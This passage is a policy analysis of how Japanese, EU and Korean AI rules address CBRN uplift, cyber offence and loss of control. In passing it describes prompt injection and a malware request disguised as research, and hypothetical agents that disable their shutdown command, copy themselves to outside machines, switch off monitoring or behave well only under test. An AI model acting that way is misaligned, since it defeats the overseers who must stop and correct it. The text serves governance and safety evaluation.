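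Even where its wording fits these risks, the Act requires little of developers. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no fines and no duty to assess a model's risks. *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (2025), a presentation by Kiuchi Minoru, then the minister responsible for science and technology policy, describes an approach in which the government writes guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and businesses cooperate. It also says that the government investigates problems and gives guidance and advice.

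Kiuchi's list of AI risks is longer than the Act's. It includes more sophisticated cyberattacks, and crime that is more sophisticated and easier to commit. "Easier to commit" is close to the idea of uplift, though it applies to crime in general. The same slide lists countering pandemics among AI's possible benefits, but it omits the risk that a model that helps researchers understand a new virus might also help someone make one.

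The Act leaves the details to a headquarters made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, which the government set up on 1 September 2025, according to The Japan Times. The headquarters prepares the Basic Plan, and the Cabinet adopts it.

### How the two plans sort risks

Both plans divide AI risks into technical, social and national security risks, but the examples changed between December and July. The table compares the risk passage in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) with the list in the July plan's governance section.

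| Type of risk | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Misjudgements, hallucinations (confident false answers), inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions |
| Social | Discrimination, criminal use, excessive dependence, privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens, disinformation | Unclear responsibility, effects on jobs |
| National security | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks |

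The provisional English versions omit some mentions of familiar harms. The Japanese text of 19 December 2025, four days before the Cabinet decision, also lists anxiety about jobs and the economy (雇用・経済不安) among the social risks. The Japanese text of 10 July 2026, also four days before the decision, mentions deepfakes in two passages where the English does not. The three dangers missing from the English versions are also missing from the Japanese texts.

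The Japanese text of the December plan has サイバー攻撃等, "cyberattacks and the like", so the national security category is open-ended. It could include a nerve-agent attack, but the only example the government gives is cyberattacks. In the same plan, the government describes AI as a "dual-use" technology. People usually use the term to warn that the same tool can help and harm, but the government uses it here to introduce a benefit, that AI could improve security technology and help build peace.

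The December plan names cyberattacks as a task for government. The National Police Agency, together with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, leads the response to cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes that misuse AI. The plan covers CBRN weapons only through general wording such as "criminal use". It covers loss of control even less, since the technical risks it lists all concern a model giving wrong or unsuitable answers.

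### "CBRNE terrorism" as police work

The July plan has more passages relevant to the three dangers, and almost all of them assign tasks to public bodies. The table follows the assignments published by Japan's Cabinet Office. J-AISI is Japan's AI safety institute.

| Passage in the July plan | Who is to act | Closest danger |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to cyberattacks, other crimes and "CBRNE terrorism" | National Police Agency (lead), Cabinet Secretariat, Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | CBRN weapons, cyber offence |
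| Cybersecurity measures under Project YATA-Shield | Cabinet Secretariat (lead) and eleven other ministries and agencies | Cyber offence |
| Evaluating frontier models to deter threats to national security | J-AISI | Could be any of the three |
| Guardrails and other technical controls | J-AISI, with the Cabinet Office (lead) and other ministries | Could be any of the three |
| Control functions built into the design of models | No body assigned | Loss of control |

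The CBRNE line extends the police task in the December plan. The government added "various forms of terrorism including CBRNE terrorism" and gave part of the work to the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. The line includes explosives, unlike the EU Code, but "terrorism" is narrower than the EU's wording. The term would not cover a chemist who accidentally releases a toxic gas after following a model's bad advice, and probably would not cover a foreign government's weapons programme.

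The Japanese sentence links terrorism to AI more clearly than the English does. In the English, "that maliciously use AI" follows "cyberattacks", so "terrorism" could mean any terrorism, with or without AI. In the Japanese, the equivalent phrase, ＡＩを悪用した, comes before the whole list and most naturally applies to all of it. The police are therefore to respond to CBRNE terrorism that misuses AI, so the sentence does refer to the weapons danger.

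The July plan's response is still thin. The only measure it mentions is better handling of "AI-related cyber incidents", which would do nothing about biological or chemical weapons. It also does not address what the model contributes. The police might watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals, which could stop an attack but would not show whether a model can coach an untrained person through making a nerve agent. That requires testing the model, and the plan does not assign this testing to the developer.

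The plan's account of national security risks also omits CBRNE terrorism and gives autonomous cyberattacks as its only example. Elsewhere in the plan, the government promotes AI for drug discovery and AI agents for scientific research, but those items don't mention that someone could misuse such tools to make weapons. An official who wanted J-AISI to work on biological weapons could cite the police line to argue that the Cabinet takes the danger seriously, while a developer could cite it to argue that the Cabinet gave the problem to the police.

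### Cyber defence and Project YATA-Shield

The government describes cyber offence far more precisely. The July plan refers to AI agents that autonomously find weaknesses in a system, construct the steps of an attack, carry it out and revise it. This is about as specific as the Hiroshima Code. It also covers an agent that attacks on its own initiative, which the EU Code's word "enabling" does not describe well.

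Project YATA-Shield, the government's package of cybersecurity measures for the age of AI, is mainly about defence. On 26 June, the National Cybersecurity Office told the government's expert panel on AI strategy that misuse of AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of cyberattacks. It said the government had published the package on the prime minister's instructions, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026).

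On 18 May the government sent a warning to public bodies and critical infrastructure operators. It asked them to make security a matter for top management, to carry out basic protective measures thoroughly, and to prepare for weaknesses to be found and fixed much faster.

Under the July plan, ministries will also start work in finance and extend it to other sectors, help train specialists, and use frontier models to look for weaknesses in important government systems. They will urge software companies to find and fix flaws early. In the hospital example, a ministry might warn the managers, and the company that wrote the patient-record software might search it for flaws. The measures mention AI developers only as partners with whom the government will cooperate, and do not call on them to check before release whether their model could find such a flaw and write code to exploit it.

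There is a good case for putting defence first, because most frontier models come from companies abroad, over which Japan has limited influence, and a repaired flaw protects a hospital whichever model the attacker uses. But a ministry also needs to know how much time it has. If a developer finds before release that its model can break into common hospital software, defenders could get a warning in time to act.

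One measure does call for J-AISI to collect information on the "cybersecurity performance" (サイバーセキュリティ性能) of AI models and evaluate it. The phrase could mean how well a model attacks, how well it helps defenders or how well it resists attack. The first two are more likely, because the measure appears among others about using AI to find flaws. At the June meeting, Ito Ren, a co-founder of the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, proposed comparing models' capabilities against the weaknesses of Japan's own systems to work out which models defenders need. Such tests would also reveal much about what attackers could do.

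One sentence in the English version looks like a duty on companies. To deal with cyberattacks, "organizations as a whole must implement risk mitigation" under the leadership of their executives. The Japanese sentence has no equivalent of "must". It ends in 取り組む, a plain verb meaning "work on" or "will work on", so it reads as a statement of policy. In both languages, the sentence is about organisations protecting themselves against attack.

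The plan's broadest security passage is about evaluating frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". J-AISI could use this to test for help with nerve agents, for autonomous hacking or for an agent that escapes from its developer. The government does not say which of these it means. The passage counts as general wording, though it is more useful than most because it at least focuses on what the model can do. Under a separate item, ministries are to create a way to feed evaluation results into rules and guidelines, through which a J-AISI finding could eventually reach developers.

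### The closest wording to loss of control

The July plan has no term for humans losing control of a model. In English, the closest phrase is perhaps "chains of malfunctions". The Japanese is 不具合の連鎖による大規模障害, in which 不具合 is an everyday word for a defect or glitch and 障害 is the usual word for a system failure. In such a chain, a wholesaler's agent might misread a stock figure and order a hundred times too much, and agents at the suppliers and haulage firms might act on the order before anyone noticed.

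If the agents worked faster than people could intervene, this would also be a loss of control. But if staff noticed in time to switch them all off, control would never have been lost. The wording fits even less well when control is lost without a glitch. An agent that disables its shutdown command to finish a task may be doing its job very efficiently.

"Control functions" (制御機能) are closer in substance to loss of control. The government wants technical standards for building these functions into AI models, and evaluations based on those standards. A shutdown command is a control function, and an evaluation could test whether a model shuts down when commanded. If the standards required models to do so, they would cover a large part of loss of control without naming it.

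The government has not defined "control functions", however, and the December plan uses the term for something else, in an item on disinformation. A footnote in the Japanese text gives watermarks and tools for checking authenticity as examples. In July the government reworded the footnote to make these examples of ways to identify AI-generated content, which leaves "control functions" with no example. A developer could still reasonably suppose that the term refers to restricting or labelling what a model produces.

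J-AISI is also to develop the ability to work on "technical controls such as guardrails" (ガードレール等の技術的制御). Guardrails are limits on what a model may say or do. For example, a filter can block instructions for making a nerve agent, and a limit on an agent's payments would help contain an agent that went beyond its instructions. The phrase is therefore at least as relevant to weapons as to loss of control. The government does not discuss whether a model might try to get around its guardrails.

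"Human in the loop" appears only in a footnote to a passage on the future of society. The footnote lists three ideas about human responsibility that are under discussion:

- "Human in the loop" means that people take part directly as the AI carries out a task.
- "Human on the loop" means that people design and monitor the process while the AI does the work.
- "Human in the lead" means that people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions.

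All three would be useful against loss of control, but the government introduces them to explain who is responsible for a decision, and a manager can be fully responsible for an agent that nobody can stop. The footnote gives no guidance on when a person should step in. At the June meeting, Naganuma Miho of the electronics company NEC said that businesses now had to decide exactly when that should happen, and that each was doing so in its own way.

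The plan's main concern about agents is responsibility. Ministries are to keep examining who should bear the loss when AI causes damage. Fukuoka Shinnosuke, a lawyer on the expert panel, said that uncertainty about this was holding Japanese companies back from using agents. Clear liability could give companies a reason to keep their agents under control, but it mostly matters after something has gone wrong, and a company bankrupted by a disaster cannot pay compensation.

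Another part of the plan concerns Japan's control over its own supply of AI. The government wants "AI sovereignty", which includes not depending too heavily on any one country or company. The Liberal Democratic Party, long Japan's largest party, had taken up the same theme in May in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Ito argued at the panel that a country able to switch between several models gives others less reason to cut off its access. Losing access is a serious risk, but it is almost the reverse of loss of control, because the fear is that somebody abroad will switch the model off.

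Both plans warn against excessive dependence on AI, which is at most "passive" loss of control. The July plan also describes "AI creating AI" as newly possible because AI can write software. The Cabinet presents this as technical progress, although the Hiroshima Code treats models that train other models as a risk.

Even the July plan therefore covers loss of control only in general terms. Its wording is better than the December plan's because a standard for control functions could become something developers have to test, but the government would first have to decide what those functions are for.

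### Claude Mythos and the changes since December

The government had intended to revise the plan about once a year but did so in less than seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the draft of 19 June highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. After the Cabinet adopted the final text on 14 July, Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) also listed the launch of Claude Mythos as part of the background. The government's own explanation refers more generally to the rapid spread of agents and to AI attacks that discover previously unknown weaknesses.

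Okada Yosuke, who heads the AI company ABEJA, told the panel that people had long known about the cybersecurity problem but now had to respond urgently because the risk had become real. Onoda Kimi, the minister for AI strategy, said that the technology and the international situation were changing far faster than expected.

This explains the new material on cyberattacks but not the CBRNE line, and the minutes of the June meeting record no discussion of that line. There were also reasons besides security for a new plan. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) begins with adapting to AI agents and strengthening Japan's AI capabilities, and the first of the plan's four parts is about getting more people and organisations to use AI.

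The wording on the three dangers barely changed between the June draft and the final text. The CBRNE line, the reference to chains of malfunctions and the passages on guardrails and control functions were all in the draft already, as the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), its English version, shows. Most of the differences that a reader might notice are matters of translation or vocabulary:

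| June draft | July text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "High-performance AI" | "Highly capable frontier AI" | English only; the Japanese of 10 July still has 高性能ＡＩ ("high-performance AI") |
| "Cyber response capabilities" | "Cyber defense capabilities" | English only; the Japanese is サイバー対処能力 ("ability to deal with cyber threats") in both |
| 自律行動型ＡＩ ("AI that acts autonomously") | エージェント型ＡＩ ("agentic AI") | Japanese only; the English has "agentic AI" in both |

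The Japanese wording corresponding to "frontier AI" did not change, so the difference between the English texts does not show that Japan adopted the term as a regulatory category in July. The Cabinet Office's Japanese draft used the term 自律行動型ＡＩ ("autonomously acting AI") for agents. The name that replaced it no longer mentions autonomous action, but the description of what agents do stayed the same.

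The public had little chance to influence the wording. The government accepted comments from 19 to 23 June, and the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, objected that this was too short and asked for about a month. The government still received about 9,000 comments, though Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of them.

One panel member, Yamaguchi Shinichi, who studies online information, asked the government to list autonomous manipulation of information as a national security risk alongside autonomous cyberattacks. That would have brought Japan closer to the EU's fourth specified risk, harmful manipulation. The final list has only the cyberattacks, although the plan deals with disinformation elsewhere. In the minutes, which record the main opinions, no member asks the government to list loss of control or a model's help with weapons.

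### The promised review of the AI Act

The July plan commits the government to reviewing its AI rules, including the Act, "proactively and continuously", on the grounds that frontier models are making risks more complex and serious. Ministries are also to gather information on incidents and evaluations at the AI headquarters and use it when they check their own rules. They will make more flexible use of Article 16, the basis for government investigations and the advice that follows them. In December the government gave deepfakes as its example of a subject for such investigations.

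Matsuo Yutaka, who chairs the expert panel, announced at the June meeting that a new working group would examine the rules for AI because of growing risks from AI and in cybersecurity. Onoda promised to keep the Act under constant review. Ikegai Naoto, a law professor on the panel, welcomed this but warned that it would be complicated to put into practice and that the review would have to look beyond the AI Act.

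Neither the minutes nor the July plan sets a deadline or proposes an amendment. The working group could recommend that developers assess named dangers, or it could leave the Act unchanged and rely on voluntary guidelines. Cybersecurity is part of the reason the group was created, so cyber offence is the most likely of the three risks to receive attention. Someone would have to raise loss of control, because the Cabinet has not yet named it.

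## Japan: what the developer guidelines and safety-institute guides say

Japan's government names all three dangers in its guidance to developers, though it covers loss of control only in part. Its guidelines for business reprint the Hiroshima Code, which has items on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. But the guidelines are voluntary, and they only encourage developers to refer to the Code. Much of the more practical advice on testing is about attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them.

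### Two sets of voluntary guidelines

Article 13 of the AI Act provides for government guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. The AI headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025, four days before the Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan. They are meant to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved in AI, so a danger that appears in them can rank no higher than "named in guidance to developers" on the five-step scale.

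According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), Japan promotes AI safety mainly through "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force, while officials consider whether regulation is needed.

The more detailed text is the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministries first issued it in April 2024 and published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. It addresses companies that develop AI, companies that build it into services, and companies that use it in their work. The ministries chose voluntary guidelines partly because detailed legal duties might hold back innovation.

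Some of the advice applies only to developers of "advanced AI systems", which the ministries define as the most advanced systems, including cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI. The definition sets no computing threshold, so developers have to judge for themselves whether their models qualify.

### The Hiroshima Code in the business guidelines

The ministries reprint the Hiroshima Code in Part 3, which is for developers. They seem to have copied the text without editing it, because the English version has page numbers in the middle of sentences, apparently left over from the original document.

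All three items survive unchanged, so on loss of control the reprint still covers only self-replication.

By March 2026 the ministries had moved the dangers named in the Code into the main text, but they had also weakened the request to follow it. The introduction to the reprint uses the wording "are encouraged to refer to" for developers of advanced systems, where version 1.01, of November 2024, used 遵守すべき, "should comply with". The 2024 version had only a summary of the Code in the main text, with the full text in an appendix. Its main text covered red-teaming and risk mitigation but did not include the words "chemical" or "biological".

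Neither wording is legally binding, but the change could matter when a customer or an official asks whether a company follows the guidelines. Under the 2024 wording, a developer of an advanced system could truthfully say yes only if it had paid attention to CBRN risks where appropriate, while under the current wording it could say yes after reading the Code and deciding to take no action.

The ministries use firmer wording in Part 2, where they say all businesses involved in AI "should act in accordance with" the Hiroshima guiding principles for all AI actors. These twelve short principles include identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks and looking for patterns of misuse, but they do not mention CBRN weapons, cyber offence or self-replication. The guidelines use the weaker wording for those dangers.

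One possible reason is that the ministries wanted Part 2 to suit more companies. Their marked-up comparison of versions 1.1 and 1.2 shows that this part used to be for businesses involved in advanced AI systems. A small firm that runs a booking chatbot could hardly test whether the chatbot helps with radiological weapons. But this reason does not explain the softer verb in Part 3, which is still only for developers of advanced systems.

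The ministries also expect developers who follow the Code to take part in the OECD's reporting scheme. 25 organisations, including nine Japanese companies, had submitted reports by March 2026. In May 2026, the OECD added a question on CBRN and cyberattack thresholds, which developers who take part would at least have to read.

### Controllability and the runaway robot

The ministries' own wording on control is broader than the Code's. Under the heading of safety, they ask all three groups of companies to "ensure controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", including through monitoring. This covers both an agent that disables its shutdown command and one that copies itself to a rented machine.

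How controllable a company's AI needs to be depends on the AI's characteristics and purposes, and on how serious and likely any violation of rights would be. The ministries explicitly include violations that result from "unintended AI behaviors". As in South Korea, the concern is partly about harm to people, but the Japanese guidelines also make human control an aim in itself, which the Korean draft Notice's definition of risk does not.

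The part for developers has a more specific example. The ministries ask for methods that minimise risks such as "loss of control of a linked robot", and suggest guardrails as one method. The Japanese in the 2024 version is 連動するロボットの制御不能, in which 制御不能 means "impossible to control". A developer reading this example might think only of machines, as with the Korean guidelines' example of loss of control.

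Another sentence seems to limit what a company is responsible for, although in English it sounds like advice against building uncontrollable AI. Under it, companies should develop, provide or use AI "within the range in which the AI business actor can control". The Japanese of the 2024 version uses the phrase 主体のコントロールが及ぶ範囲で ("as far as the company's control extends"), and the sentence is about preventing harm when people use AI for something other than its intended purpose. A developer that published its model for anyone to download could cite the sentence to argue that a stranger's attempt to make a nerve agent was beyond its control.

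Version 1.2 also describes developers as remaining responsible for further training after a system is in use, which the 2024 version did not. This training includes "alignment", which the ministries explain as making a model behave in line with human intentions and values. This is close to the ability to modify a model, one of the three abilities in the EU Code's definition of loss of control. But the passage only describes what developers do, and does not ask them to check whether a model's behaviour has really changed or the model is just behaving well during the test.

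Developers of agents should also read the appendix, which has a section on AI's benefits and risks, according to the ministries' outline of version 1.2. The law firm Oh-Ebashi reports in the *Oh-Ebashi Newsletter* (2026) that the ministries reorganised and expanded the account of AI risks in this version. The firm advises companies working with agents or robots to pay careful attention to the risks the guidelines identify.

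### Protecting a model and testing whether it can attack

The business guidelines also have a principle called "ensuring security", under which companies should prevent unauthorised people from changing how an AI behaves or stopping it. The principle is about protecting the AI system and does not cover cyber offence.

The security principle is also meant to keep unauthorized people from stopping a model, which is almost the reverse of the concern about loss of control, that authorized people might be unable to stop it. A developer that made an agent very hard for intruders to interrupt could find in an emergency that its own engineers could not interrupt it either.

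The ministry's more detailed security advice also focuses on attacks against AI systems. *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025), by an expert subcommittee of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, contains draft guidelines on technical measures for AI security. The final guidelines followed in March 2026. The draft concentrates on prompt injection and denial-of-service attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker words an input, or hides instructions in a web page or file, so that the model produces something it should not. A denial-of-service attack overloads the system until it slows down or stops. The subcommittee also describes three other attacks on AI systems: poisoning training data, tampering with models, and trying to copy a model by analysing its answers.

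Cyber offence does appear in one example. The subcommittee describes an attacker who pretends to be a security researcher and asks the model to write malware. If the model complies, the attack on it has succeeded, and it has also helped prepare an attack on someone else. The subcommittee advises developers to train models on safety standards so that the models refuse requests that encourage illegal acts. It notes that developers already use this measure for AI safety more broadly.

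Training a model to refuse would make it less useful to criminals, but a refusal test does not measure what the model could do. Suppose one model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for malware, but its single answer is a working attack on a hospital's patient-record software. Another answers all 100 with code that does not run. The second model does far worse on the refusal test, but the first is more dangerous. A developer would have to test the models' ability to attack to find this out, for example on practice systems like those in the Korean AISI's benchmark.

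The same limit applies to data from Ailbreak, an online game that the National Institute of Informatics runs to gather examples of attacks on language models. The subcommittee reports that the game has collected about 58,000 attempts, of which 8,911, or about 15%, succeeded. These data can help developers strengthen safeguards, but they cannot show how much harm a criminal could do with the answers. The 15% success rate also applies to the game, not to frontier models in general.

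The subcommittee left AI agents out of the draft because the technology was changing too fast for it to settle on a list of threats and countermeasures. It expected that more autonomous systems might bring different kinds of threats or more severe ones, and hoped the ministry would add to the guidelines as needed. An appendix summarises a list of threats to agents from OWASP, a software-security foundation. The draft therefore has little guidance specifically for a developer whose agent breaks into a website on its own initiative.

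### J-AISI's evaluation guide

J-AISI published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in 2024 and revised it in March 2025 to cover systems that handle images as well as text. The guide is for developers and for companies that build AI into services, so any danger J-AISI names in it counts as part of its guidance to developers.

J-AISI defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency as well as safety in the narrower sense. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic risks to society. A nerve-agent attack is a physical risk, so help with weapons is included. But a company could also write a long safety evaluation that covers only fairness and privacy, as it could in South Korea.

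The perspectives in the guide include harmful output, high-risk or unintended use, and security. A developer would probably place the dangers as follows:

- **CBRN weapons** fit under harmful output if the model gives instructions for making one. They also fit under unintended use if someone turns a chemistry assistant to that purpose.
- **Cyber offence** fits under the same two perspectives, despite the name of the third. The subcommittee quotes the aim of the security perspective, which is to prevent leaks of confidential information and unintended changes or stoppages caused by unauthorised manipulation. An evaluator could give a model full marks for security even if it was excellent at breaking into other people's computers.
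- **Loss of control** has no obvious place among the three. An agent that copies itself to a rented machine may produce no harmful text, and nobody need be using it for the wrong purpose. Security would cover the case only if an intruder had caused it.

A developer also has to consider who might be harmed. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) describes a study from October 2025 of AI's effects on society. J-AISI says the study went beyond direct effects on end users, which seem to have been the subject of the evaluation guide. With weapons and cyberattacks, the end user may be the attacker and the victims may never have used the model, so a developer that asked only whether its product was safe for customers would overlook those victims.

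In September 2025 J-AISI released a free evaluation tool based on its two guides, with the source code and test data. Companies can use it as it is or adapt it to their own systems, so they no longer have to turn general advice into test questions themselves. A developer worried about weapons risks could add its own questions, but questions alone would not measure uplift.

### J-AISI's red-teaming guide

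The red-teaming guide explains how to test an AI system from an attacker's point of view. Testers plan and carry out attacks on the system, assess the results and use them to improve its defences. In March 2025 J-AISI added detailed procedures and reports based on a trial with a prototype system.

The subcommittee recommends the guide for cases like one of its examples, a company chatbot that looks up answers in internal documents. A user might type a prompt designed to extract confidential data, or plant instructions in a file that the chatbot will later read. In both cases, a person causes the harm and the company that runs the chatbot suffers it. J-AISI has also published a survey of known attacks on AI systems, which testers can use alongside the guide.

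A model that acts against its operators does not fit this arrangement, because the AI system is then the attacker and the company's controls are the target. Testers could adapt the method by, for example, giving an agent a task that it can finish quickly only by switching off a monitoring program, then checking whether it does so and whether anyone notices. But they would first have to consider that the model itself might be the attacker, and a method built around human attackers does not naturally lead them to do that.

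The table places the Japanese texts for developers on the five-step scale. "Open" means that the published descriptions fit more than one degree.

| Text | Loss of control | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 19 December 2025 | Named in guidance at most | Named in guidance at most | Named in guidance at most |
| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | Named in guidance: controllability, a runaway robot, self-replication | Named in guidance | Named in guidance |
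| Draft AI security guidelines, December 2025 | General wording at most; agents excluded | General wording ("illegal acts") | Named in guidance, through the malware example |
| J-AISI evaluation guide | Open | At least general wording | At least general wording |
| J-AISI red-teaming guide | Open | Open | Open |

### What J-AISI has tested and announced

J-AISI's report of March 2026 describes more work on methods than on particular frontier models. J-AISI took part in joint tests with safety institutes from other countries, and the results of the second and third rounds came out in July 2025. The second round was about how to evaluate models in different languages. This matters for all the dangers, because a safeguard that blocks a request for nerve-agent instructions in English might fail in Japanese. In January 2026, J-AISI and private Japanese security companies also took part in a red-teaming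 event in Singapore.

On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos model later became part of the background to the July plan. J-AISI says the purpose is cooperation for "a trusted AI ecosystem". This could mean anything from exchanging research to testing models before release, so the memorandum alone is not evidence that J-AISI has examined an Anthropic model for any of the three dangers.

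Much of J-AISI's work in Japan is about helping companies use AI. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on practical trials, which has teams for robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). The robotics team could contribute to work on control, at least for machines. A separate project, begun in October 2025, is developing safety benchmarks from the developer's point of view.

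J-AISI is also small. It had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, and estimated that the US institute and the EU's AI Office each had about 60 and the UK institute about 200. The December Basic Plan called for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff, which would match the US institute but still be less than a third of the UK's total. J-AISI says that a shortage of specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment difficult. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose many partner bodies have different rules on handling information, which makes it hard to respond quickly.

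The staff shortage matters more now that the government has widened J-AISI's task. In its March report, J-AISI said the United States had added national security to the scope of AI safety. The July plan then gave J-AISI the job of evaluating frontier models to deter threats to Japan's own national security. J-AISI already has some of the contacts it would need, since the National Police Agency, the National Security Secretariat and the Ministry of Defense are in the group of ministries that works with it. But it still listed "in-house capabilities for AI evaluation" among what it had to develop.

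## What a developer must do about a named danger and an unnamed one

A signatory to the EU Code must take each danger on the Code's list through a fixed series of steps that ends in a decision about whether the signatory may release the model. South Korea's guidelines describe a similar process, but the developer chooses which risks go into it. In Japan, a developer may skip the process.

### From a named risk to a release decision

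Samwald and colleagues set out the process in Commitments 2 to 4 of the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories must complete the full process at least once before they put a model on the EU market.

Commitment 2 covers risk identification. The Code puts each named risk on every signatory's list, so a developer does not have to find it. The developer's own work begins with writing scenarios of how the harm could come about. For CBRN weapons, one scenario might describe a beginner who wants to grow a dangerous germ, and another a trained team that already has a toxin and wants to harm more people with it. Signatories must write an "appropriate" number of scenarios, with no minimum, so a developer could write one about the beginner and overlook the team.

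Most of the work comes under Commitment 3. The developer collects information that does not depend on its own model, for instance from published research, past incidents and interviews with experts. It then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which can include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to catch unexpected behaviour. Testers have to draw out as much ability as the attackers in the scenarios could. They may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because refusals would hide its abilities. The drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most tests. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well.

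The developer uses the results to work out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". After release, the developer keeps monitoring how people use the model and how the model behaves.

Commitment 4 requires the developer to make a decision based on the estimate. For each named risk, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a cyber tier. A model reaches that tier once it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must also describe the safeguards for each tier and forecast when one of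 its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

The developer then applies a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, or soon will not be, the developer must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule applies to further development as well as release, which matters for loss of control because a model can escape its developer's control before it is released.

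Signatories choose their own risk tiers and their own standard of acceptable risk, and the Code doesn't set a figure for how many expected deaths would be too many. But they must justify these choices in writing to the AI Office and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

### When the risk is not on the list

Conventional explosives are not among the four named risks. A developer considering them has to compile its own list of possible risks, using information about incidents and similar models, and decide which are systemic. It might decide that explosives are not a systemic risk, because older models and printed manuals offer much the same help.

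| Step | Named risk, such as CBRN | Unnamed risk, such as explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Getting onto the developer's list | Automatic | Only if the developer judges the risk systemic |
| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Required | Required only after that judgement |
| Standard for an acceptable risk | Capability tiers | Capability tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | Required | Required only if the developer uses tiers |

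A developer that leaves explosives out still creates a record of that decision, because it must describe how it identified risks in the report it sends to the AI Office. An official who disagreed could ask why it left them out. When the rules name a risk, the official can ask for the test results without first arguing that the risk should be included.

A named risk does not always require much work from the developer. The drafters accept less detailed scrutiny for smaller risks, and a simpler method if it can conclusively rule a risk out. A developer also does not need outside evaluation for a model no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. A developer whose model is poor at biology could therefore assess the risk of biological weapons quickly, but would still have to reach a conclusion and defend it.

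Companies that have not signed the Code have no list of named dangers, so whether the rules cover a danger depends on how they read "systemic risk". A wrong reading has been more expensive since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

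### A model that helps novices towards a biological weapon

Tests could realistically show that people without laboratory training get much further towards a biological weapon with a model than without it, judging by one of the uplift studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers may also have to act when results are unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

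In the EU, a signatory must compare the result with its tiers. OpenAI's second CBRN tier is close to this case. A model reaches that tier if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done without the model, which OpenAI judges by the tools available in 2021. The Code does not specify a baseline. OpenAI's choice is cautious, because comparing a model with today's rival chatbots would show less uplift from the same answers.

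The signatory must include biological weapons in its assessment, but it can decide how much help is too much and whether its safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. A company that has not signed could try to leave them out by arguing that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, though Recital 110 of the AI Act makes this a weak argument.

If a South Korean developer got the same result, Article 32 would require it to assess and mitigate the risk, provided its system was state of the art and passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. An epidemic would plainly have the broad and serious effect on life that the article covers. Below the threshold, the article requires nothing. The bigger gap is that no Korean rule requires the developer to run this test. A company that tested only for bias and wrong answers would miss the danger and could sincerely report that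 it had found no risk to life.

In Japan, the guidelines for business encourage the developer to refer to the Hiroshima Code, which names CBRN weapons. J-AISI's perspective on harmful output would also cover the test. But the developer could read both texts, note the test result and release the model without breaking any Japanese AI rules.

### A model that finds and exploits software flaws unaided

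By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic gave the model to partners for defensive work and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Suppose another developer's model can both find such flaws and exploit them without human help.

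The EU Code's definition of cyber offence lists automated discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits as examples, so a signatory has to assess the danger even if it built the model for defenders. The defensive purpose matters later, when the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's suggested safeguards include limiting access to vetted users, and Anthropic's arrangement is one example.

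A signatory has the most freedom in judging how serious a capability is. OpenAI's second cyber tier covers a model that removes the bottlenecks for small groups of attackers, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The third covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Most real results would fall between these descriptions, so two companies with equally capable models could put them in different tiers and apply different safeguards.

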